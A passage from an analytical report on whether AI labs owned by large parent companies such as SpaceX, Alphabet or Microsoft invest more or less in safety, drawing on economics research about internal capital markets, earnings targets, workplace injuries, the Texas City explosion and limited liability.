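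The best evidence in favour of internal funding comes from Maksimovic and Phillips, who used American census records of individual factories to measure productivity directly. In 2002 they found that conglomerates shift resources to their more productive divisions when demand grows. In *The Industry Life Cycle, Acquisitions and Investment* (2006), they studied businesses that needed more money for investment than they earned. Such businesses were generally less likely to buy or open factories. In growing industries, belonging to a conglomerate reduced this effect, mostly for the conglomerate's most productive units. A unit in a growing industry was also more likely to buy factories if its parent's main division was less productive and in a declining industry.

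This looks like winner-picking. Studies of capital spending may also miss part of what conglomerates do, since ordinary capital spending differed little between the two kinds of firm while acquisitions differed greatly. Factory purchases accounted for 36% of conglomerates' growth within growing industries, compared with 9% for single-industry firms. But Maksimovic and Phillips also found that conglomerates were especially reluctant to close factories in declining industries when the business was short of cash, which could reflect either patience or the soft budget constraint.

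How closely the divisions' businesses fit together may explain some of the disagreement. Shenoy (2021), in *Firm vertical boundaries, internal capital markets, and firm performance*, found that investment flows to the divisions with better opportunities when the divisions sit at different stages of the same production chain. A cloud business and the AI lab it supplies with computing form such a chain. Advertising and AI fit together more loosely, and rockets and AI more loosely still, though that would change if SpaceX put data centres in orbit.

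Corporate socialism therefore seems real but far from universal. The evidence is strongest for small divisions in unrelated businesses, under managers who own little of the company.

### When outside money dries up

Even a headquarters that allocates money badly can be worth having when outside money is hard to get. Matvos and Seru estimated this benefit as well as the cost of corporate socialism. They measured stress in financial markets by the TED spread, the gap between the interest rates on loans between banks and on short-term American government debt. The cost of outside money hardly changed when the spread was below one percentage point, but it was almost 50% higher at 1.5 points and more than 250% higher at 2 points.

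They fitted their model to data from 1980 to 2006 and then simulated the following years, changing only the cost of outside money. In the simulation, moving money between divisions offset 16% to 30% of the stress of the financial crisis, compared with firms that had no internal capital market. The simulated conglomerates became more valuable relative to stand-alone firms in 2008 and lost that advantage once markets recovered, roughly as real ones did.

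With internal funding, a firm puts too much money into weak divisions in ordinary years, but in a crisis it can keep good projects going when a stand-alone firm would have to stop. The estimates come from a model, though, and they concern a general financial crisis in which a conglomerate's other divisions could still earn money.

### Research after a merger

Headquarters finds research harder to judge than a factory. Researchers know far more about a project's chances than their bosses do, and they have a reason to exaggerate those chances if headquarters can take their money away. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, argues that top managers may avoid novel projects altogether because they expect this exaggeration, and that a conglomerate that is good at moving money between divisions may therefore end up with mediocre research.

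Seru compares firms that completed a friendly merger with firms that had agreed to one but saw it fail for reasons unrelated to research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. He uses the second group to estimate how the first group's research would have fared if those firms had stayed independent. He measures the amount of research by the number of patents, and its novelty by how often later patents cited them.

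Novelty fell by about 60% in the acquired firms relative to the firms whose mergers failed. The drop came from diversifying mergers and was larger where the acquirer already moved a lot of money between divisions. Firms that merged with a company in their own line of business showed no such change. Inventors left both groups at similar rates, so the drop wasn't simply due to the best people leaving. Among those who stayed, the average inventor's impact fell by more than half.

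Some of the novel research may have moved outside the acquirers. They entered more alliances and joint ventures after the mergers, and the cases where this happened accounted for about 40% of the effect. Seru also found no difference in market value or accounting performance, which suggests that the acquirers made up for at least part of the loss. According to the published abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research tend to let divisions control their own research budgets. That is only a correlation, but it fits the explanation, because researchers have less reason to distort what they report when headquarters isn't deciding whether to cut their funding.

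Koh and colleagues interpret the merger result differently. They also find that acquired firms' output falls by about four patents a year relative to firms whose mergers failed, but acquirers' output rises by 15 to 18 patents a year relative to would-be acquirers whose deals collapsed. They think layoffs, relocation and worry about jobs hurt the acquired firm, while sharing knowledge between divisions helps the combined firm.

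Their wider comparison of conglomerates with single-industry firms between 1984 and 2007 supports this. Conglomerates spent less on research but got more out of it. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of research spending was associated with 143% more patents in conglomerates and 71% more in single-industry firms. The gains were larger where a conglomerate's divisions used similar technology, and where a senior executive such as a chief technology officer coordinated the research.

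Both sets of results can be true, because an acquirer can gain more patents than the target loses while the target's programme declines. The group's total is little comfort to anyone who cares about that particular programme. There is some direct evidence that acquired researchers change direction. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* (Bena, Erel and colleagues) compared the text of patents and found that after a completed merger, inventors from the acquired firm produced patents 29% to 47% more specific to the acquirer's technology. By analogy, a safety team inside a large company might drift towards problems in the parent's products and away from dangers that no current product poses.

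It is less clear whether conglomerates tolerate failure better, which matters for safety research because much of it won't work. Li, Qiu and Wang, in *Technology Conglomeration, Strategic Alliances, and Corporate Innovation*, found that firms working in several active fields of technology form more alliances and produce more novel or influential patents, which they attribute partly to tolerance for failure. But Koh and colleagues tested that explanation on their own sample of conglomerates and found no sign that these firms filed more patents in new areas of technology.

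Patents are an awkward measure of safety work. A team that finds a dangerous ability in a model and delays its release has produced nothing to patent, and it may have made a sister team miss its launch date. Ordinary research rarely disrupts another team's launch, so the studies may well understate the pressure on safety teams.

### What finance chiefs say they do

In all of this evidence, headquarters' reasoning is inferred from what the divisions spent. For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes asked decision-makers directly. In 2010 they sent a questionnaire to the finance chiefs of 992 diversified companies in Western Europe, and 115 replied.

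Many firms practiced both winner-picking and corporate socialism. Of the finance chiefs, 84% at least sometimes picked winners by moving money from divisions with strong cash flow to divisions with better opportunities, and 47% at least sometimes practiced corporate socialism by spreading money more evenly than financial criteria suggested. Regular winner-pickers were more likely to spread money this way (52%) than the others (22%). About a quarter of firms sometimes limited a division to the cash it had earned itself, a limit under which a loss-making AI lab could not survive.

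Theories of why headquarters spreads money evenly found less support. Among the 54 finance chiefs who regularly spread it that way, only 13% gave much weight to keeping division managers from leaving, the motive in Scharfstein and Stein's model. About 20% cared about preventing self-serving investments, the motive in the model of Rajan and colleagues. The most common reason, at 37%, was to show people what role a division will have in the firm's future. Only 11% of finance chiefs thought their division managers would work harder if they ran independent firms, although 43% thought they would be more entrepreneurial.

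Nearly two-thirds of the finance chiefs surveyed gave great weight to the *payback period*, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. In firms with unrelated businesses the figure was 80%, perhaps because a headquarters that doesn't understand a business wants early proof that it works. A payback rule is bad for slow work such as research, and worse for safety testing because its benefits seldom appear in the accounts. But headquarters' own strategic information (83%) and the abilities of division managers (79%) ranked above every financial measure, so the parent's leaders have room to act on safety if they believe it matters.

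Managers at headquarters may never see the decision, though. On average, about 40% of capital spending needed no approval from headquarters. Large firms typically required that approval only for projects that cost more than about €2 million. Under rules like these, a new data centre would always need approval from headquarters, but a cut in a safety team's computing budget might not.

How the money arrives also matters. *Looking Inside a Conglomerate* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2009) uses the internal accounts of one European conglomerate with over 100,000 employees and 22 business units. The accounts show both what headquarters planned to give each unit and what the unit actually spent. The paper treats long service, local nationality and an engineering degree, which the company valued highly, as signs of a division head's power.

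Division heads' power didn't affect the annual plan, but it mattered a lot when headquarters received unexpected money, which happened eight times between 2001 and 2006 when it sold stakes in other companies. In an average unit, these windfalls raised quarterly investment from 0.89% of assets to 1.36%. The increase was 1.30 percentage points larger under long-serving division heads than under the others. These powerful managers' units did not later perform better, so headquarters was probably not just backing its ablest people.

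This result comes from only one company, but it suggests that a safety team should want its money in the annual plan, where formal procedures seem to limit influence. The team would still need to check how much it actually received, because in ordinary quarters the units' investment fell short of the plan by 0.57% of assets, well over half of what they did invest.

### A lab as large as its parent's main bet

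An AI lab inside a conglomerate probably gets some protection when investors pull back, but suffers some harm when another division has a bad year. The size of each effect is hard to estimate because the biggest labs differ from the divisions in these samples. In the spin-off study, the median division had sales of $253 million in 1997 dollars, while the median parent had $1.1 billion. By contrast, AI accounted for about 61% of SpaceX's total capital spending in 2025.

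A parent can protect a small division much more easily than a large one. Take an invented company whose advertising business brings in 100, and suppose that it falls to 60:

| | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's planned spending | 10 | 70 |
| Other projects' planned spending | 60 | 20 |
| Shortfall after advertising falls to 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Smallest possible cut to the lab without borrowing | 0 | 10 |

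The small lab's parent can protect the lab's budget by trimming its other projects by a sixth, though it may choose to cut everything in proportion, as the oil companies seem to have done. The large lab's parent would have to cut the lab or borrow even if it cancelled every other project.

A large lab doesn't fit Shin and Stulz's results for large divisions either. Investment in their largest divisions depended on those divisions' own cash flow and hardly at all on that of other divisions, but these were mostly established businesses with substantial earnings. A lab can be the biggest spender in the group while earning much less than it spends, so it depends on other divisions' money as a small division does. None of these studies separately examines divisions that combine a large budget with this dependence.

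The finding that strong divisions get too little money looks especially doubtful for AI. SpaceX's accounts do not suggest that headquarters has been underfunding its most promising business to keep the others happy. Scharfstein's results suggest that Musk's large shareholding may be part of the reason. Seru's result applies more readily, at least to xAI, whose new owner came from a different industry. It would predict less novel research there over the next few years, possibly including safety research, although Koh and colleagues would attribute much of any decline to the disruption of the merger.

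The insurance is also weaker against trouble in AI itself. In 2008, a conglomerate could draw on divisions whose earnings had little to do with the banks' problems. If customers and investors turned against AI, a parent that had built data centres for itself and for other labs would lose rental income just as its own lab lost revenue, and its lenders would probably demand stricter terms. In Dai and colleagues' model, a headquarters short of cash favours its safer divisions, and almost any division would then be safer than the lab.

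## Do firms cut safety when money is short, or when targets are tight?

A lab may lay off safety testers when it runs short of money, or give them too little time when it has to meet a launch date. Both reduce testing, but a rich parent company can prevent only the layoffs. It may even have set the launch date itself. Whether a lab is safer inside a conglomerate therefore depends partly on which pressure does more harm.

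Economists and accountants have measured how safety changes when money is short or targets are tight in factories, airlines and coal mines, where they can match injury and accident records to the owners' accounts. Nobody has measured this at AI labs.

### When cash runs short

The most thorough study of money and safety is Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They used a US government survey of injuries from 2002 to 2009, which covered about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms. They expected safety to be easy to cut because its benefits are slow and hard to prove. Most firms don't track what they spend on it. Patterson-UTI, a drilling company that did, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about a third of its overheads.

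When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These figures compare each workplace with itself in other years (*establishment fixed effects*), so they don't merely reflect heavy industry being dangerous and borrowing heavily. Earlier debt predicted injuries but later debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

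The results for cash were weaker. Firms with more cash coming in had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Perhaps well-managed firms both earn more and hurt fewer people. To separate the effect of cash from that of management, they looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
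|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of firms with profits abroad | More cash, 8.7% fewer injuries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of firms with much debt falling due | Less cash, 11.9% more injuries |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | More cash, 8.4% fewer injuries |

Cohn and Wardlaw scaled these percentages up from actual changes in injuries of about 2.4% and 2.8%. The percentages are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which was almost 15% of a firm's assets, while the tax holiday and the credit crisis each moved cash by only about three-tenths of that. Each test also has a weakness. Injuries at the firms with debt falling due were already on a different path before the crisis. The tax result keeps its size but loses statistical significance in one of two models when the comparison workplaces come from the same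 industry. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces in 19 firms. Still, the three events affected largely different firms, so it is unlikely that all three tests are wrong in the same direction.

The oil test is small, but it matters most here because it tests cross-subsidy. It applies the idea behind Lamont's study of the 1986 oil collapse to injuries instead of investment. When oil prices rose, the parent's oil business had more cash to share, and workers in its other businesses were injured less often. This suggests that a division's safety can benefit from money earned elsewhere in the company and, by the same logic, suffer when an unrelated business has a bad year. In both the oil test and the tax test, the effect was stronger at firms with more debt, so safety at SpaceX's lab probably depends more on the parent's finances than it does at Alphabet's or Microsoft's.

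Airlines show a similar pattern, with an important exception. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate later fell by 7.4%. For an average airline in the 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against explaining the pattern by some managers being good at both profits and safety.

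But the effect came mostly from the smaller airlines. At the largest ones, profit had no clear effect on accidents. In separate data on less serious incidents, the large airlines reported slightly more of them when profits were high, though they may only have been reporting more carefully. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the federal regulator may inspect them more strictly and leave them less room to cut safety. Under either explanation, a parent company's money would matter less for safety at a big lab than at a small one, but the second applies only if a regulator inspects big labs strictly.

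Other airline studies mostly agree with Rose. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) also found more accidents at less profitable airlines, but debt made a difference only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress lost more luggage and ran late more often. These are not safety failures, but they suggest that many kinds of care decline together.

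*Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) examined American safety inspection records in thirteen industries from 1972 to 1987 and found that firms with more debt had safer workplaces, but only when their operating margins were fairly low. Debt could plausibly make firms safer because a firm that could go bankrupt may have to run everything more tightly, including its machinery. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that Filer and Golbe did not compare each workplace with itself over time. They also point out that a firm can cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule an inspector checks. That last point seems right, and it applies equally to a lab's safety commitments. But even Filer and Golbe found that among the least profitable firms, those with better margins were safer. The effect of debt is disputed, but there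 is much less dispute that very low profits are bad for safety.

### Does extra money help as much as a shortage hurts?

*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) gives some reason to doubt that money and safety rise and fall together, and therefore that a richer parent always means a safer lab. It examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in American states' corporate taxes. Injuries rose by 6% in the year after a tax increase, or by 9.4% in a stricter comparison between neighbouring counties across a state border, but they did not fall after a tax cut.

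This finding conflicts with the tax holiday and oil results, where extra cash seemed to help, and it rests on few tax changes. But if it is right, a parent protects safety mainly by covering a lab's sudden losses, and paying the lab more than it needs would do little.

The study also compared workplaces in the taxed state with workplaces of the same firm elsewhere, and injuries still rose in the taxed state. If a firm with plants in many states had spread the tax bill across all of them, the taxed plants would have looked no worse than the others. Instead, they seem to have borne most of the cost themselves, which is discouraging for anyone counting on headquarters to cover losses. Another possible explanation is that higher taxes make any investment in that state less worthwhile, including investment in safety, even for a firm with plenty of cash.

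Tax increases had the strongest effect at firms that only just met stock analysts' profit forecasts. Those firms were also under pressure to meet the forecasts, which a shortage of money does not explain.

### Two cents a share

Listed companies publish their profits every quarter, and missing the forecast even slightly can make their share price fall sharply. eBay's fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. A firm that expects to miss narrowly can often make up the difference by postponing some spending or making people work harder. A firm that expects to miss by a lot has little reason to try, and one far ahead of the forecast has no need to.

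To separate the effect of tight targets from that of a shortage of money, Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked at firms that matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, assuming that many of these had strained to do so. Their data covered 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, about 1 in 24 workers at the firms that just met or beat forecasts had a recorded injury in a year, compared with 1 in 27 at the others. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at about 12% in their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

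A shortage of money does not easily explain this pattern, because the firms that missed their forecasts badly did not have the most injuries. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where workers produced more per head and where the firm had made unusually deep cuts to optional spending, which includes training and supervision. Injuries can rise without anyone deciding to accept more of them. Caskey and Ozel think that managers and workers overlook safety because the target is close and an accident seems remote.

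The effect was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms with large government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. AI labs have few unions and no insurance scheme that charges them by the number of unsafe answers their models give, so of these three pressures, government contracts probably come closest to applying to them.

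Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. BYU News reports in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* that the chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that performance differed from the goal, in either direction. This doesn't fit easily with Rose's result, because it implies that an airline far below its profit goal is safer than one just below it. The results may differ partly because Rose estimated a single straight-line effect of profit, which could not have shown a peak in the middle.

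A soft budget constraint doesn't seem to remove this pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2021 study of Chinese state-owned companies, the kind of firm Kornai had in mind. The state could have waited for profits, but it still set a target. Under pressure to deliver those profits, these companies too released more toxic gas, apparently because they spent less on controlling it.

### What changes when the owner changes

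Private equity buyouts come close to a test of which pressure matters more. In a buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and takes its shares off the stock market. The company then has more debt, which ought to make it less safe, but it no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched 244 buyouts of listed American companies to injury records and found that injuries per worker fell by 11.1% to 15.0% after the buyouts, relative to similar workplaces. The fall was smaller where the buyout involved more debt, consistent with the earlier work on debt. It was larger at companies that many analysts had followed and at those whose big shareholders had bought and sold quickly.

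Cohn and colleagues call their evidence that targets matter more than money speculative. Buyouts change many things at once. Executives told them that the new owners collected more information at every level, sometimes including safety figures. The new owners also had a motive to improve safety because they planned to sell. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

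Coal mines have moved in the opposite direction. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed American mines as they passed between private and stock-market ownership, so the coal, the tunnels and most of the equipment stayed the same. When a listed company bought a mine, or the mine's owner listed its shares, output per hour rose by 13.2%. Owners also took more of the risks that seldom cause accidents. Safety violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those they thought very likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average.

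The whole effect came in years when coal prices were falling. Private owners faced the same prices, so a shortage of money alone doesn't seem to explain it. Gilje and Wittry think the difference is that scattered shareholders, unlike someone who owns and runs a mine, can't tell whether a bad year was bad luck, so a manager who fears for his job pushes up output to prove that he is competent. If they are right, a lab with a listed parent is most at risk when the parent has disappointing results that its managers need to explain away. xAI recently moved from private investors to a listed parent.

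Oversight from headquarters can reduce or increase violations at a firm's sites. A 2020 study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (also described by UCLA Anderson Review) found fewer violations at sites that managers could easily reach from headquarters. When the firm was under pressure to meet a profit forecast, however, those sites had more violations than the others. In Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein's theory, an owner monitors more closely than a bank, and this result supports it. But closer monitoring only makes sites follow the owner's wishes more faithfully, and in some quarters the owner mainly wants to meet the forecast.

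Lenders can apply similar pressure through *covenants*, promises in many loans such as keeping net worth above a set figure. If a borrower breaks one, even by a dollar, the lender can demand its money back, which gives it a strong say in how the firm is run. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compared American firms just on either side of such limits. In the year after a breach, accidents in the safety regulator's enforcement records rose by 22% and the value of penalties by 83%. The effect came from firms that had no credit rating or were heavily in debt, and it was weaker where unions were strong.

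A firm close to its debt limit faces both a shortage of money and tight targets, because lenders restrict new borrowing and also push for lower costs. SpaceX's bridge loan came with a cap on debt. If the group came close to such a cap, the lenders' demands would affect every division, however safe or profitable.

### What happens to work that nobody counts

Economists have a standard explanation for why targets harm safety even at firms with enough money. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set it out in a 1991 paper on *multitask* problems, in which one person has several jobs and the employer can measure only some of them. They showed that a strong reward for the measured jobs draws effort away from the others, and that an employer may do better to offer no reward at all.

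Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an engineer will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her employer asks for 30 hours on getting a model ready for release and 10 on testing it for dangers, and she agrees. The employer then adds a bonus for progress towards release. Each hour beyond 40 is more tiring than the last, and the bonus is just large enough to make the 45th worthwhile, so she now works 45 hours. But an hour of testing earns no bonus and tires her just as much as an hour on the release, so she puts all 45 hours into the release. The employer gains 15 hours of release work but loses all 10 hours of testing. If the model is worthless without testing, the employer would have been better off paying only the salary.

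The example is extreme because the engineer doesn't care about safety for its own sake. Many people who test AI models presumably do care, and they would test for longer. But the argument doesn't depend on greed or a shortage of money. A larger budget would pay for more engineers, who would all be offered the same bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest either weakening the reward for the measured job or dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured jobs and another, on a fixed salary, does the rest. For a lab, dividing the work would mean having a separate safety team whose pay and promotion don't depend on launches. This works only if the release team can't use up the safety team's time or computing power, which a bonus would encourage it to do.

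### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled out through a tall vent open to the air, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The dead had been working in or near temporary office trailers that stood too close to the unit.

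BP was not short of money, having made more than $15 billion in profit the year before. But the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in 2007 that BP had set the refinery targets of cutting its budget by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of its equipment was in disrepair. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the vent to a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. Cohn and Wardlaw say the board also partly blamed the disaster on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Some operators had worked twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

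BP also tracked personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, and the rate at Texas City was low. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its plants were safe from fires and explosions. Preventing falls is a different job from preventing explosions, and BP had rewarded the one it could measure. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's problem, except that both of the competing jobs were called safety.

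The Baker panel was more cautious than the Chemical Safety Board about blaming cost-cutting, and did not find enough information to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld safety spending to save money. It seems more likely that headquarters set a total for savings and left the refinery to decide what to cut. The finance chiefs in the European survey described much of their own budgeting this way. Under that arrangement, a dangerous cut can be made without anyone at the top having to choose it.

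The Texas City disaster shows that a parent company with billions in profit can run a division as if it were nearly broke. One disaster can't show how often rich parent companies do this, especially one that people study because it went so badly.

### Do unsafe firms pay for it later?

If carelessness ruined firms, the market would eventually correct these problems, whether or not the firms had a rich parent company. The evidence on this is mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's market value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in its injury rate. They estimate that each injury costs a firm about $99,000, much of it in higher wages for dangerous work, though they warn against taking the figure too literally.

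*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) reports a bleaker finding. In records of over 100,000 organizations in Oregon across 25 years, those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and did not last as long. According to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*, the team judged safety by claims for disabling injuries and counted a business as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. The organizations with the best prospects gained most from being unsafe. The data can't explain why, according to a university summary, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020). Busy, growing firms might have both more injuries and better chances of survival, without one causing the other.

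The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns the value of listed companies and the other the survival of all kinds of organizations. But the Oregon result casts doubt on the idea that financial security makes firms careful. If secure firms gain most from cutting safety, removing the threat of bankruptcy removes only one of the reasons to cut it.

### From injuries to AI failures

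How much of this applies to AI labs depends on how similar an unsafe model is to an unsafe factory. They differ greatly in how harm is recorded and who suffers it. The workplaces that Cohn and Wardlaw studied had about four injuries a year for every hundred workers. The law required firms to record them, and the victims were employees who could complain, join a union or ask for more pay. Nobody keeps a comparable count for AI models. The failures that worry people most are rare or have never happened, and most of the victims would be strangers to the lab. A lab might still fear being sued, but that puts weaker and slower pressure on it than injuries to its own staff would.

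This difference probably makes the problem worse. If firms under pressure let injuries rise when they have to count them, they should be even more willing to neglect dangers that appear in no record. The coal mines and Texas City both support this, since in each case the neglected risk was one that usually caused no harm. A possible catastrophe may get more attention from executives than a minor injury, but that evidently wasn't enough at BP, where everyone knew the plants could explode. The largest airlines are a counterexample, because their accident rates didn't depend on their profits, though they had a regulator with the power to inspect them and a public that counted crashes.

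The size of the effects does not carry over to AI labs. A 12% increase in workplace injuries is no basis for estimating how much more likely a hurried lab is to release a dangerous model. Workplace safety and AI safety may also depend on different resources. A factory can buy more safety with money alone, but a lab's tests use computing power and senior researchers that its product teams also want, and those can be scarce even when the lab's parent has plenty of cash.

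Release dates could easily work the way profit forecasts do. A date that a lab has announced, or that its parent has built into a sales plan, is public and easy to check, and missing it by even a week can look like failure. The quality of the testing behind the release is less visible and harder to judge. If the comparison holds, testing should suffer most when a lab can only just make its date. A lab that is months behind has already missed its date, so it loses little by testing for another two weeks, and a lab that is well ahead has time to spare. Researchers could check this by comparing how long labs tested models released exactly on schedule and models released late, but they would need records that labs mostly keep private.

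AI labs also face pressure to meet profit forecasts. A parent with 10 billion shares needs $200 million to raise its quarterly profit by two cents a share. A large lab could contribute a good part of that by hiring more slowly or renting less computing power for a few months, and safety work would be a tempting place to start because no customer would notice right away. Stand-alone labs face the same pressure once they sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has, but a parent with several strong businesses can look for the extra profit outside its lab.

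So a parent's money should help safety most at a lab that would otherwise be small, indebted or close to running out of money, as xAI was before the merger. At a lab that investors would fund anyway, the parent's targets probably matter more than its money.

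## Does a parent with more to lose make a lab more careful?

A parent's wealth can affect safety even if none of it reaches the lab's budget. If the lab harms someone, a rich parent has more to lose in court than a struggling lab does, and a scandal may drive away customers of the parent's other businesses. Both risks give the parent a selfish reason to insist on caution, as long as it would bear the losses itself.

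### A firm can't lose more than it has

Courts can't collect more from a firm than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this limit can lead people to take too little care. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than that. By the same reasoning, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

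Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI lab could cause a harm of 1,000, and that spending 5 on testing would cut the chance of it from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth doing because it saves society 1% of 1,000, or 10, on average. The firm itself saves 1% of whatever it could lose.

| Who decides | Most it can lose | Expected saving from testing | Does it spend 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone lab with assets of 100 | 100 | 1 | No |
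| Rich parent, liable for the full harm | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Rich parent, protected by limited liability | 100 | 1 | No |

*Limited liability* means that a company's shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay its debts. A parent is a shareholder in its subsidiary, so the rule usually protects it too. In the last row, the parent can abandon the lab and lose only the 100 that the lab owned, so its other wealth gives it no reason to test.

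In this example, testing is worth its cost only to a firm that could lose at least 500. That assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell shows that this can make even a fairly poor firm careful. If a court would accept the testing as reasonable care, spending 5 on it removes the firm's risk of paying instead of halving it. A firm with assets of 300 then avoids an expected loss of 6, so it tests. Under strict liability, it would avoid a loss of only 3 and wouldn't test. But a court has to know how much testing is reasonable, which is hard to judge for a technology that changes every few months.

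Even a fully liable parent takes too little care when the potential harm exceeds any firm's assets, because it can lose only what it owns. Suppose an accident would cause 1,000,000 in harm and the parent owns 5,000. Testing that cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% is worth 10,000 to society but only 50 to the parent. The parent would therefore pay 5 for the testing, but not 100.

The largest labs already have a lot to lose, whoever owns them. The merger with SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). If SpaceX were liable for everything xAI did, the most shareholders could lose would rise from $250 billion to $1.25 trillion. In Shavell's model, this matters only for harms above $250 billion, so it makes no difference to an ordinary lawsuit over something a chatbot said.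 A parent's liability should matter more at small labs and at labs close to bankruptcy, where owners would otherwise have little to lose.

### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

American pollution law offers a real-world test of what happens when a parent company gets more protection from liability. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the owners and operators of toxic sites have to pay to clean them up, which costs an average of $43 million for the worst sites. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, the government sometimes tried to bill its parent. Federal appeals courts, each of which covers several states, disagreed about when it could. Some courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held parents liable only when there were grounds to *pierce the corporate veil*, which means ignoring the legal separation between two companies because of fraud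 or a similar abuse.

The Supreme Court settled when a parent is liable for a subsidiary's pollution under CERCLA on June 8, 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent now has to pay only if a court can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the operations that caused the pollution. Overseeing the subsidiary's finances, approving its budget and setting general policies are not enough to make the parent liable.

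The ruling gave parents more protection in roughly half the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel used this difference to measure how protection affects pollution in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). They followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies, an average of 2.8 per parent, from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in areas where the law had changed with plants elsewhere, before and after the ruling. Many parents had plants in both kinds of area, so Akey and Appel could compare plants owned by the same parent, which rules out explanations such as one company having a bad year.

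In the five years after the ruling, subsidiaries in the affected areas released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants did. Among plants with listed parents, the rise was about 17%. Plants without a parent showed no increase, so a local boom or a change in public attitudes is unlikely to have been the cause.

Neither output nor employment rose at the plants, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. Instead, Akey and Appel found that efforts to reduce pollution in the production process, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. Work on operating practices, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change. A safety commitment could weaken in the same way if a lab kept following its published procedures but stopped investing in better tests.

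The extra pollution came from the less solvent subsidiaries, judged by how late they paid their suppliers. This fits Shavell's argument, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay for the damage itself. The ruling also seems to have left some subsidiaries weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%, possibly because parents left less money in them.

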